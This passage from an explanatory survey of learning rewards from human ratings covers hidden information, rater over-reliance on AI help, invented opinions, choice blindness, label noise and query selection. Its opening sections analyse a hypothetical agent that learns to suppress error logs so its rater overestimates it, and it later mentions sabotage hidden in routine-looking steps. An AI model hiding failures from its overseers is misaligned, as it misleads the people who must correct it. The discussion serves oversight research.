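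Suppose a successful installation is worth 10 points to the rater, a visible failure −5, and a hidden failure −10. The hidden failure is worse because nobody knows that it needs fixing. Stopping without trying is worth 0, and an attempt succeeds half the time. When the log is silent, the rater thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure and an 80% chance that it never tried, so the rater values the silent log at 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2.

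| What the agent does | True average value | Average value as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 0 | −2 |
| Attempts with normal logging | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Attempts with errors suppressed | 0 | 4 |

Normal logging is the best policy, but suppressing errors looks best, so training teaches the model to suppress them. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater comparing an honest failure (−5) with a silent log (−2) will choose the silent log 95% of the time. If the silent log hid a failure and the rater could see that failure, they would choose the honest log more than 99% of the time. More labels would only measure the 95% more precisely. Lang and colleagues prove that even with unlimited comparisons, standard training favours whichever policy looks best given the rater's beliefs.

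In this example, the agent benefits from hiding errors as long as the rater's suspicion is below 5/(5 + r), where r is the extra harm from hiding a failure. With r = 5, the threshold is one half. Making raters more suspicious can therefore stop the agent from hiding errors, but it creates a different problem.

Suppose the rater now thinks there is a 60% chance that a silent log hides a failure, and an installation attempt succeeds only 20% of the time. The agent should stop, since an attempt with normal logging is worth −2 on average. But stopping leaves a silent log, which the rater now values at −6. The agent learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because the rater prefers a visible failure to a silent log.

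Lang and colleagues identify two problems that can arise when raters cannot see everything that happens. In *deceptive inflation*, the policy looks better than the best policy because it makes raters overestimate it more. In *overjustification*, the policy gives up real value so that raters underestimate it less. Neither requires the AI to intend anything. Lang and colleagues prove that at least one must occur if the same events always look the same to raters and training picks a policy that is worse than the best one because of what raters cannot see. The proof also assumes that raters weigh their beliefs sensibly and make only random mistakes, an assumption Lang and colleagues consider optimistic.

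### Working backwards from what the rater believed

In an early experiment, people watching a video of a simulated robot hand sometimes thought it had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. Their approval taught the robot to put its hand there. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, point out that the same labels would have been useful to a learner that knew about the mistake. It could have interpreted the approval as a reward for grasping the ball.

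The same reasoning can work for the silent log. A learner given the rater's suspicion of 20% and the value of 0 for stopping could calculate from the apparent value of −2 that a hidden failure is worth −10.

Knowing the rater's beliefs is not always enough to recover the true values from the labels. In the installation example, a success leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely, the labels determine only the average of their values, which is 10. The true values are 10 and 10, but the labels would be the same if a success were worth 30 with errors suppressed and −10 with normal logging. A policy trained on those incorrect values would suppress errors whenever it could.

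Lang and colleagues give the general condition for recovering the true values from labels. Let G list the true value of every possible history, and let B be a table of the rater's beliefs, with a row for each log giving the probability of each history. The rater then values the logs at B·G. If a different reward function could change the true values by some nonzero G′ for which B·G′ = 0, every label would be just as likely with the change as without it, so no amount of data could reveal it. The true values can be recovered, up to an added constant, exactly when no such change exists.

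Recovery therefore depends on knowing the rater's beliefs, on the rater choosing according to Bradley–Terry given those beliefs, and on the beliefs differing enough between logs to distinguish the possible rewards. Lang and colleagues prove that if the last condition holds, slightly wrong assumptions about the beliefs cause only slight errors in the recovered values. They also simulated four versions of the installation examples. Standard training chose the wrong action in all four, while a learner that knew the rater's beliefs chose the right one in three. They attribute one of those three to luck, because the labels did not determine the right action.

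Nobody could write down a rater's probability for every possible history of a real agent, so Lang and Forré describe a belief more simply, as the features a rater thinks an output has. In their example, a rater scores programs on whether they have a security hole, a syntax error, simple code and a valid solution, but misses the hole in one program. If the rater never notices a hole in any program, the labels contain no information about how bad holes are, and a reward model that gives extra points for holes would fit the data perfectly.

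This changes if we add one program with a hole that the rater notices. Suppose the rater gives 2 points to a valid program with no other notable features, and −3 to one that is the same except for a visible hole. The learner can infer that a hole lowers the score by 5 points and subtract 5 from the program whose hole the rater missed, even though the rater still gives that program 2. More generally, the method works if the true features of every possible output can be written as a weighted sum of the features that the rater saw, or thought they saw, in the examples.

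A person then only has to say how bad a security hole is, which they can do by looking at an obvious one. Something else has to find the holes the person misses, because the method assumes the learner has the true features of each output. Lang and Forré suggest taking both the features and the rater's beliefs from the internal representations of a large AI model, but they leave testing this to future work.

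### Helping raters to check

A more direct solution is to show raters what they are missing. The rater of the installation log could easily judge the agent if given a complete record of its commands and their results. When an output is long or difficult, raters may also need someone to point out the fault.

Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a language model to write critiques of answers and showed the critiques to people looking for faults in those answers. With the critiques, people found more faults than without help, in about the same time, and rated the answers lower. The biggest increases were in the minor faults and omissions they found, with a modest increase in the accuracy errors they found. They edited only 15.3% of the model critiques they used, so most of the extra faults were recorded in the model's own words.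 CriticGPT is a later model of this kind for computer code, and some of its tests used bugs that people had inserted.

A longer list of faults does not necessarily lead to a more accurate verdict. Studies can measure accuracy directly when their questions have known answers. Jain and colleagues and Xu and colleagues did this with crowd workers, and Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) did it in *Confirmation bias* with 192 people who answered questions on medicine, law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The raters in the table were not specialists. Jain and colleagues and Xu and colleagues offered help only on items where the AI's confidence in its own answer was low.

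| Study | Help | Raters without help | Raters with help | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Search results and quoted evidence | 69.3% | 73.3% | 60.5% |
| Recchia and colleagues | Conversation with a chatbot | 55% | 71% | 75% |
| Xu and colleagues | The AI's two likeliest answers, with explanations | 28.4% | 38.3% | 37.7% |

Help made the raters more accurate in all three studies. But raters in Recchia and colleagues' study would have done better by always accepting the chatbot's answer, and those in Xu and colleagues' study did about as well as the AI alone.

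### When help makes raters trust too much

The averages combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, and the results for the two differ greatly. In Xu and colleagues' study, showing people two suggested answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI's answer was correct, but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong. People tended to fix on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.

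Raters who copy an AI assistant's judgments harm reward learning, because a human label adds most where the assistant is mistaken. The harm is greater when the assistant and the policy are similar models, because they may well miss the same faults.

Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help to find the cause of this over-reliance. When raters saw the AI's reasoning and a correct verdict, they were right 86% of the time, compared with 71% without help. When the verdict was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters without help. Showing raters search results and quoted evidence, without any reasoning or verdict, avoided the problem. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI would have been right, and was about the same where the AI would have been wrong (64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without help).

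Recchia and colleagues showed people the chatbot's arguments for both possible answers before they talked to it. These people moved less towards the chatbot's own answer and were more accurate when it was wrong. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the researchers found no reliable overall benefit. Jain and colleagues also presented opposing arguments, which neither helped nor hurt.

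Letting people do their own research does not fully solve the problem either. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people became more confident in a model's long answers after checking them online, even when the answers were wrong.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an influential 2022 experiment in which people talking to a chatbot outperformed both unaided people and the chatbot alone. On the factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the chatbot were less likely to be right. The participants' overall success may have come mostly from answering the questions they already knew and deferring to the chatbot on the rest. This strategy does not require anyone to notice the chatbot's mistakes, and it helps less as models can correctly answer more of the questions that people can.

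### Splitting a judgment into parts

A rater who cannot check a forty-step proof as a whole may be able to check each step. Researchers have long proposed dividing hard judgments this way, with people or AI answering the parts. Xu and colleagues tested a version in which GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine parts and answered them. It gave people the parts where its confidence was lowest, then combined all the answers into one.

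Accuracy was 25 points higher than that of unaided raters on questions about long passages, 18 points higher on Humanity's Last Exam and 10 points higher on questions that needed a web search. It was 41.7 points lower on graduate-level science and the same on all three datasets about deception. These figures are rough because the test had only 122 questions across eight datasets.

Splitting the question failed on deception because none of the smaller questions GPT-5-mini wrote addressed it. Given a conversation about gardening in which the AI might be acting suspiciously, the model wrote questions about gardening. Better instructions could fix that, but some faults may be impossible to break into parts that can be checked separately. Checking each step is enough to verify a proof, but it can miss sabotage by an agent whose steps each look routine.

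A person's help is also most useful when the AI can tell which items need it. When Jain and colleagues sent people only the sentences the AI was least certain about, along with quoted evidence, accuracy over the whole set was 91.3%, versus 87.7% for the AI alone. A similar scheme in Xu and colleagues' study gained only 0.4 points. On the deception datasets, the AI's confidence did not predict whether it was right.

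Practice may improve raters' accuracy as much as assistance does. In the last round of Jain and colleagues' experiments, unassisted raters from the same pool scored 82.7%, up from 75.1% in the first. By then, the quoted evidence no longer made a measurable difference, and raters who saw the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence were less accurate than those who worked alone.

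## When raters have no settled preference

Time, evidence and practice help when one answer is better and the rater has missed why. Suppose instead that the bread chatbot writes two correct answers of the same length, one brisk and one chatty. A rater who can understand and check both may never have thought about which tone they like, but will still pick one if asked which answer is better.

### Opinions on laws that do not exist

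Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. In *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), George Bishop and colleagues demonstrated this by asking people about the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist. About a third of respondents took a side. When interviewers began by giving people a chance to say they had no opinion, only about one in ten took a side.

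Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, ran a similar test in Britain. They found that 15% of people supported or opposed an imaginary Monetary Control Bill, and 11% took a side on an imaginary Agricultural Trade Bill. The figures are probably lower than the American ones because the British questions had a middle option, "neither support nor oppose". Between a fifth and a quarter of people chose it, and Sturgis and Smith suspect that many did so to avoid admitting ignorance. Jones, in *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?*, reports a YouGov poll in which 18% of Britons had a view on Bishop's act, split evenly for and against repeal.

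People seem to guess what an unfamiliar question is about, then answer from views they do hold. The British answers don't fit the political scientist Philip Converse's 1960s argument that people without an opinion answer as if flipping a mental coin, since those who took a side backed the Monetary Control Bill by two to one. Labour supporters were significantly more likely than others to back the agricultural bill, and Sturgis and Smith think they took it for a measure on aid and debt relief for poor countries. Swatton, writing in the politics journal *Renewal*, likewise describes many survey answers as made up on the spot but shaped by a person's basic political outlook.

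A rater with no view on two legal explanations might pick the more confident one because they like confident prose. If most raters do the same, the reward model will learn to score confident prose higher, which is worse for reward learning than if they had picked at random.

Earlier questions can also affect whether people answer at all. In the British survey, people who knew more about politics were less likely to give an opinion on the bills, but people who said they were interested in it were more likely to. The effect of interest was stronger when the interviewer had asked about it first, perhaps because people wanted to be consistent. Raters who have just passed a qualifying test may feel a similar pressure to have a view on everything.

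Children will answer even stranger questions. In *On Asking Children Bizarre Questions* (1980), Martin Hughes and Robert Grieve asked five- and seven-year-olds questions like "Is milk bigger than water?" and "Is red heavier than yellow?" Nearly all the children answered, and according to *Is a jumper angrier than a tree?* (Waterman, Blades and Spencer, 2001), they did not ask for clarification or show any uncertainty. The 2001 paper's own experiments suggest that the form of the question was partly responsible. Most children answered nonsensical yes-or-no questions, but said they didn't know or didn't understand when a nonsensical question was open-ended. A pairwise query resembles a yes-or-no question because it supplies the possible answers and a rater only has to choose one.

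### What people say they would pay

Economists face a related problem when they ask people what a clean river or a new health service is worth to them. People tend to state a higher amount than they pay when the money is real, a gap known as *hypothetical bias*. *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) collected 28 studies that measured hypothetical and real payments in the same way. Across 83 comparisons, the median ratio of hypothetical to real value was 1.35, and a few ratios were many times higher. The bias was smaller when people chose between options than when they had to name an amount, which is mildly encouraging for pairwise queries.

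Warning people that respondents usually overstate what they would give can reduce the overstatement. In *Unbiased Value Estimates for Environmental Goods* (1999), Ronald Cummings and Laura Taylor read people a script with this warning, and their hypothetical votes on donating to a cause then came out close to real votes. But a script of this kind failed in *Eliciting Willingness to Pay without Bias* (2008), a field experiment by Blumenschein, Blomquist and colleagues in which people with diabetes considered buying a programme to help manage the disease. Asking people how sure they were, and counting only those who were "definitely sure" they would buy, worked there.

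These people did have preferences, unlike those who judged an imaginary law, but the question left out what they would have to give up to act on them. Most raters are in the same position, because they never have to use the answer they choose. A rater might reward a 2,000-word answer about a failed loaf for being thorough, but skim it if the loaf were their own. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gets closer to real use by having people compare responses to questions from their own ChatGPT history. When a synthetic query describes a situation nobody has been in, the rater has to imagine the consequences as well.

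### Raters who do not notice a swap

In 2005, psychologists asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly showed them the other face and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Failing to notice such a swap is called *choice blindness*. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) looked for it in people rating chatbot responses.

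Wu recruited 50 people online and gave each of them 20 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences collected by Anthropic. For half of the pairs, once participants had chosen, Wu showed them a single response on a new page, told them they had selected it as the better one, and asked why. For four of the 20 pairs, Wu swapped in the response they had rejected. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, leaving 91% unreported, and 39 of the 50 did not object to any of their four.

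One participant had chosen a response explaining that people call Lucifer the morning star because of the planet Venus. The next page showed a response that said Lucifer was itself a planet, and the participant praised this one as specific and accurate.

The reasons participants gave suggest that raters do have some preferences. In 69 of the 200 swaps, the reason fitted the response the participant had originally chosen, even though they did not object to the one on the screen, so they evidently remembered something about their choice. The reason fitted the swapped-in response in 42 cases and was too vague to match to either in 71. Some participants may have noticed a swap without saying so, and 40% showed some awareness of the manipulation at some point in the study. Participants may also have chosen for a good reason and then forgotten which of two unfamiliar texts it applied to, especially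 when the texts were similar.

The 91% is not an error rate for labels either, because in ordinary labelling the software records the choice and nobody swaps it, and many interfaces keep both responses on the screen. The sample was small and came from one recruitment site and one dataset. Wu's margin of error, 86% to 94%, is probably too narrow, because each person contributed four swaps and people who miss one are likely to miss others.

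Wu also found that participants' choices matched the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% that random clicking would give. This comparison can't show whether the new raters, the original raters or both were unsure, or whether they had different preferences.

### What reversed labels do to a reward model

Wu next tested how many bad labels a reward model can tolerate. Wu took all 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF and reversed the labels on a random share of them. Wu then trained a small reward model with 86 million parameters and a larger one with 2 billion, and tested both on 8,552 test pairs with unaltered labels. The table gives results for the small model. The last column is the share of test pairs for which the model favoured a different response from the one it favoured when trained on the original labels.

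| Labels reversed | Fall in accuracy | Test pairs with a different favourite |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11.3% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20.4% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 43.7% |

As the share of wrong labels rose, the average score gap between preferred and rejected responses shrank much faster than accuracy fell. The gap halved at about 16% wrong labels for the small model and about 33% for the larger one.

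The Bradley–Terry model explains most of the difference. Suppose raters prefer one response 90% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 2.2. If someone reverses a random 20% of the labels, that response wins only 74% of the time and the gap falls to about 1.05. The same response still scores higher, and accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. With enough data, random reversals don't change that order until they reach 50%, when the labels contain no information.

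Accuracy also hides changes that cancel out. With 10% of the training labels reversed, the higher-scoring response changed in 11.3% of the test pairs, but accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. So about 6% of the pairs must have gone from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. Many of these were presumably close pairs, where the test label itself may be little better than a guess, and retraining on the original labels would probably have changed some of them too.

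A smaller gap does not always matter. Halving every score leaves the ranking of responses unchanged, so a system that picks the highest-scoring response would behave as before. In reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, halving the scores would have the same effect as doubling the penalty. A change in what the scores respond to is more harmful. As Wu reversed more labels, the small model relied more on length, and the correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed.

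Wu also used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. A reward model trained with half the labels reversed chose no better than chance, as scored by a model trained on the original labels. Its own top score kept rising with the number of responses, as it would for any scoring rule, including a random one. People did not judge the chosen responses, so the test measures agreement with the original reward model, not with human preferences.

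Mistakes like these can go unnoticed for a long time. Wu cites UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset with a scoring bug that people found only by inspecting examples, months after its release. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

### Why mistakes on close pairs did more damage

In a further test, Wu reversed 30% of the labels, selecting them by the size of the score gap between the paired responses. The reward models remained largely intact when the pairs with the largest gaps were reversed. Reversing those with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal in both models and changed the small model's preference in 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% for the largest gaps.

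Wu's explanation is that close pairs have an outsized influence on what the reward model learns. Bradley–Terry training supports this as long as the labels are right, because it weights each label's effect on the scores by one minus the probability the model gave that label. A correct label on a clear pair, to which the model already gives 95%, has a weight of 0.05, while a label on an even pair has a weight of 0.5, ten times as much. Once a reward model has learned that gibberish is bad, further examples of gibberish teach it very little, and it learns finer distinctions mainly from close pairs.

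But the same formula gives a reversed label on a clear pair a force of 0.95, which should make it the most harmful kind. Something else must outweigh this, perhaps the redundancy among clear pairs. If a thousand pairs show that answers should address the question, the correctly labeled ones can override the reversed ones, whereas a subtle distinction may appear in only a few pairs, all of them now reversed. Wu did not test this explanation, and the result needs to be replicated on other datasets before anyone relies on it.

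Reversing every close pair is also much harsher than what undecided raters do. If they guess on the closest 30% of pairs, they will choose the original label about half the time, so only about 15% of all labels change. When people have no preference between two responses, an even split of labels is the correct result. Wu's test is a better model of raters who all lean the same wrong way on close calls, for example by choosing the longer response when they can't decide. Wu also didn't measure how strongly the human participants preferred their choices, so the evidence that weak preferences are easier to overwrite comes from AI judges.

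### Asking again and asking someone else

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* provides some direct evidence on strong and weak preferences. In the repeat test described earlier, where overall agreement was 68%, people repeated their "much better" choices more often than their "slightly better" ones. The sample was so small that this difference could easily be chance, but it led the researchers to evaluate their reward model only on "much better" choices, which made up 291 of the 821 comparisons.

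For each person, the researchers had an AI model pick the 15 pairs with the largest relevant differences from about 100 candidates, so near-identical responses can't explain the inconsistency. Some of the reversals may be milder than they look, because people could answer "about the same", and moving from "slightly better" to "about the same" would count as a failure to repeat the choice.

Experts disagree too, even with plenty of time. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 16 people with at least a master's degree compare long research reports written by AI. Three raters judged each of 5,651 pairs, and two raters agreed 71.4% of the time. Agreement was highest on law and on science and technology, and lowest on the arts and daily life. The pairs were hard by design. Lv and colleagues kept only the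 two best reports for each question, reasoning that a reward model learns little from pairs that are easy to tell apart.

Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, measured how much this choice matters. Five experts ranked reports from six AI systems in sets of three, spending 45 to 50 minutes on each set. Pairs of experts agreed 55.0% of the time, counting it as a disagreement if only one declared a tie. They agreed on 73.1% of comparisons between the best and worst systems, but only 55.3% of those between the two best. As chatbots improve and more of their answers are good, low agreement will probably become more common.

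Like the test–retest figure, an agreement rate between people can have very different causes. Lv and colleagues' experts agreed 71.4% of the time, which the paper treats as a practical ceiling for any model that predicts the majority label. That would be the ceiling if all experts agreed on 43% of the pairs and chose at random on the rest. The agreement rate would be the same if each expert had an 83% chance of choosing the generally favoured report on every pair, but a perfect model could then match the majority of three experts about 92% of the time. Lv and colleagues' own model reached 65.7%, which is close to the limit in the first case and far below it in the second.

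### Random error, disagreement and answers made by the question

Raters can give inconsistent labels because they make random mistakes, because they want different things, or because they form a preference only when asked. Asking the same people again, asking other people, and changing how the question is presented can help distinguish these causes.

| Cause | Same person, asked again | Different people | Different order or wording | Remedy |
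|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Sometimes changes | Differ about as often | No consistent shift | Average more labels |
| Real disagreement | Mostly the same | Differ in stable ways | Little change | Model people separately, or decide how to weigh them |
| Preference formed by the question | Often the same if nothing else changes | May agree | Shifts in a predictable direction | Vary the presentation, rewrite the query or drop it |

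Averaging labels works when raters differ because of random error, but it hides real disagreement. If 60% of people want brisk answers about bread and 40% want chatty ones, more labels will only measure that split more precisely. A single reward model will still score brisk answers higher, and a policy that maximises the score will give everyone brisk answers. Developers have to decide whether to accept that, offer a setting or learn each user's taste, because the labels can't determine which option is best.

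Hwang and colleagues found signs of real disagreement among their experts. One expert's rankings mostly followed how relevant and complete the reports were, while another's gave more weight to whether citations supported the claims. Greater expertise did not remove these differences. In a follow-up, experts reconsidered passages where they and an AI judge had disagreed about relevance. They often accepted the AI's judgment on questions near their own field, but were more likely to call the difference subjective on questions they had written themselves.

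A 1977 experiment that Wu cites shows how a question can create a preference. Shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings, and almost four times as many chose the pair on the far right as the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason. Averaging their choices would have wrongly ranked the right-hand pair best. Shuffling the order turns this bias into random error, and Wu's software shuffled the chatbot responses. There is no similar fix for bias from length or confidence, because these are properties of the responses themselves.

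Answering a question can also create a lasting preference. Wu describes follow-up experiments on choice blindness in which people later favoured faces that experimenters had falsely told them they had chosen. In other experiments, reversing people's political answers shifted how they intended to vote. High test–retest agreement may therefore mean that the first query created the preference measured by the second. To check, researchers could ask some people only the second time, with the options presented differently, and compare the results.

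Raters sometimes disagree only because the question is badly defined. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026), two human annotators judged whether later astronomy papers had answered each of 90 research questions. The task was about the content of papers rather than taste, and the instructions included worked examples, yet the annotators gave the same label less than half the time. Their kappa was 0.17, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Mao blames categories such as "substantially answered" and recommends replacing them with conditions that people can check. "Which response is better?" is even vaguer, so raters who seem to disagree about a response may be interpreting the question differently.

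### Short questions and unfamiliar situations

If questions can create the preferences they are meant to measure, someone has to decide which answers should count. In *One-Step Hypothetical Preferences* (2018), AI alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong proposes relying on the answers a person, as they are now, would give to a brief hypothetical question with little explanation. Such questions are useful because people use few of their preferences at any one moment. Someone kneading dough isn't thinking about politics or music, but could give a view on either if a friend asked. Armstrong is wary of long chains of arguments and imagined experiences, because whoever designs the chain can influence what the person ends up preferring.

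The fictitious laws are a problem for this proposal. Bishop's question was brief and people answered it in their ordinary state of mind, but they had no view of the act. Keeping questions short limits how far a questioner can change someone's mind, but it doesn't guarantee that the person already had a view. Asking the same thing in several brief ways and giving little weight to answers that change could strengthen Armstrong's rule. That would catch many invented opinions, though not those based on a guess that every wording encourages.

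Brief questions also seem to exclude anything a person would have to study before answering. A defender of Armstrong can reply that people need only supply simple judgments, which a machine can combine, as in Lang and Forré's security example. This reply is more convincing when faults can be added up than when a judgment depends on the whole, such as whether a novel is good.

Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety and decision theory, doubts that even people's sincere, immediate answers can be trusted. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), Dai notes that machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and sees no reason to expect human values to be different. An AI that tried to do what people wanted could still change their circumstances faster than their moral thinking could adapt. While searching for what people like most, it could also find the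 moral equivalent of an adversarial image, such as an irresistible option or a persuasive but mistaken argument. Searching for the responses raters most approve of is a small-scale version of the same process.

One reply to Dai is that people can often judge unfamiliar situations easily. The trolley problem is one example, and general principles, such as not causing needless pain, apply to many situations nobody has faced. But Dai's argument requires only that people misjudge some unfamiliar situations and that a powerful optimiser is likely to find them.

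A harder objection is that calling an answer "unreliable" requires a standard of correctness. A network that reads a handwritten 5 as a 7 is wrong because the writer meant a 5, but nobody has an answer key for values. If a person's values are whatever they would say, a strange answer to a strange question expresses those values as much as any other answer does. Dai's worry makes more sense if the standard is what the person would endorse after careful thought in good conditions. But careful thought can involve the long chains of argument that Armstrong distrusts, and people may disagree about which conditions are good.

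The two positions rarely conflict over questions about bread, where most people's first answer is probably close to their considered one. They do conflict over questions such as whether people should be allowed to copy their minds and give each copy a vote. Most people could answer in a few seconds, so Armstrong's rule would seem to let the answer count, while Dai would have little confidence in it. A cautious developer could record such answers as provisional and avoid training a policy to act on them until people have had time to think, argue and change their minds.

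## Choosing questions by how well people can answer them

A learner that can choose its own queries should use raters' time on the most informative ones. Choosing the queries whose answers are hardest to predict helps when the uncertainty is about what the rater values. But an answer can also be hard to predict because the rater would be guessing, in which case it is almost worthless to the learner.

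*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot learning how fast its owner wants it to reach for a plate. If every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely, a question that splits the range in half should rule out the most possibilities. The robot therefore asks whether the owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, but the owner can't tell the two speeds apart.

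### Information gain

*Information gain* separates the two kinds of uncertainty. It is the amount by which an answer should reduce the learner's uncertainty about what the rater values, in bits:

information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | values)]

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability that is 1 bit for a fair coin flip and 0 for a certain outcome. The term H(answer) is the learner's uncertainty about what the rater will say. The term E[H(answer | values)] is the rater's own uncertainty, meaning how unpredictable the answer would still be to someone who knew exactly what the rater values. The E means the learner averages this over all the values it considers possible.

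Suppose the bread chatbot's developers think a rater is as likely to want short answers as detailed ones. They can show the rater one of two pairs of answers, each with the shorter answer on the left.

| Pair | Chance of "left" if the rater wants short answers | Chance of "left" if the rater wants detail | Learner's uncertainty | Rater's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three lines against two pages | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |
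| 190 words against 210 words | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 bit | 0.97 bits | 0.03 bits |

The learner gives "left" a probability of one half for both pairs, so a rule based only on the learner's uncertainty cannot choose between them. But comparing three lines with two pages provides about 25 times as much information. If the rater chooses "left", the learner's probability that the rater wants short answers rises to 95%, compared with 60% for the pair of similar length.

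Christiano and colleagues used a related rule in their original version of RLHF. They trained several reward predictors and asked raters about the comparisons on which the predictions differed most, as *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes. Predictions of 0.95 and 0.05 differ far more than predictions of 0.6 and 0.4, so this rule would also pick the pair with very different lengths. ReQueST used the same rule for its "uncertain" clips.

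### When a surface cue decides the answer

Suppose the chatbot opens all its short answers with a friendly sentence, and the rater always picks the friendlier answer. Shown a three-line answer on the left and a two-page answer on the right, the rater will pick the left one whether they prefer short or long answers, so the choice gives no information about which length they prefer.

The learner still uses the probabilities in the table. Each "left" answer multiplies the odds that the rater wants short answers by 0.95/0.05, or 19. The learner is 95% sure after one answer and 99.7% sure after two, even if the rater wants detail. By then, the calculated gain from another query like this is only about 0.01 bits, so the learner moves on to other questions and never corrects the mistake.

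The pair of similar length would have done less harm. Each "left" answer multiplies the odds by only 1.5, so the learner would need eight to pass 95%. Queries that look more informative under a response model also do more damage when that model is wrong.

A better response model would help, but shuffling the answers wouldn't. If the learner assumes a 50% chance that friendliness alone decides the answer, the calculated gain falls from 0.71 to 0.23 bits, and a single answer of "left" makes the learner only 65% sure. A pair with equally friendly answers would still offer 0.71 bits, so the learner would choose that pair instead.

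A response model can account for a misleading cue only if someone suspects the cue first. If the model is built on the assumption that raters can spot the wrong step in a fluent proof, it predicts that they will answer confidently and correctly, and information gain ranks the query as easy.

### Easier questions for robots

Before Bıyık and colleagues' paper, a popular method in robotics was *volume removal*, which picks the query whose answer should eliminate the most hypotheses about what the person wants. For a choice between two options, the score is 1 − p² − (1 − p)², where p is the learner's overall probability that the person answers "left". The score reaches its maximum of 0.5 whenever p is one half, as it is for both bread pairs and for a query with two identical options.

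Bıyık and colleagues proved that a query with identical options is always optimal under volume removal. They argue that the method worked in practice only because its search tended to settle on other queries before finding these useless ones. Information gain takes about as much computation and gives identical options the lowest possible score, zero.

The researchers then tested the two methods on people. Fifteen participants judged the behaviour of a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and twelve judged a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had chosen them. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also said less often that they couldn't tell the options apart, and preferred the behaviour learned from those questions.

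This is good evidence against volume removal, but weaker evidence for information gain in general. The study did not include randomly chosen questions, and in the paper's simulations, questions chosen for information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random ones. Participants also first ranked the features of the robot's behaviour, to encourage consistent answers, and those features were visible.

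Bıyık and colleagues also modelled an "about equal" option, though they tested it only in simulation. The model assumes that people have trouble noticing small differences in value. At their setting, people choose "about equal" 46% of the time when two options have the same score, and 10% of the time when the scores differ by 3. The learner can therefore infer from an "about equal" answer that the two scores are probably close. The option reduced the number of wrong answers from simulated users under both methods, and learning was still faster with information gain.

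Their stopping rule subtracts a penalty from each query's information gain and ends the questioning when the result is negative for every remaining query. With a penalty of 0.1 bits, it is worth asking a rater to compare three lines with two pages, but not 190 words with 210. The penalty can reflect the rater's time or how hard the options are to interpret. However, the rule relies on the same response model, so a learner misled by the friendly sentence would stop asking while it was still wrong.

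The time people take to answer can also change which kind of question is best. *Beyond Labels* (2026) divides information gain by estimated response time for questions about the sentiment of words. Ranking a set of words gave more information per second than picking one word from it, and this advantage grew as the set grew, up to ten words. Both the gains and the times were estimates, and the best kind of question depended strongly on the assumptions behind them.

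### Items that are too different to compare

Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* that people also struggle to compare two items that are too dissimilar. For example, someone who wants a page of advice about bread may not have a useful opinion on whether a one-word answer is better than an encyclopedia. Their method, Info-Synth, includes this difficulty in its model of how people respond.

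Info-Synth represents every item as a point in space and the user as another point, their ideal. The user tends to prefer the nearer item. If a and b are the squared distances from the ideal to items A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((b − a) / (σ√(a² + b²)))

σ sets the amount of noise, and Φ is a curve that turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The square root makes answers noisier when both items are far from the ideal. The table shows an example for a user whose ideal is at 1 on a line. For Φ, it uses the same S-shaped curve as Bradley–Terry, with noise levels chosen so the two models agree on the middle row.

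| Positions of the two items | Chance of picking the nearer item, constant noise | Chance of picking the nearer item, Info-Synth |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 and 0.1 | 58% | 71% |
| −1 and 1 | 97% | 97% |
| −10 and 10 | Nearly 100% | 71% |

Under this model, the best query is a pair of items whose midpoint is the learner's current estimate of the ideal. The items are a moderate distance apart, along the direction in which that estimate is least certain. Info-Synth can calculate such a pair directly, without scoring a long list of candidates.

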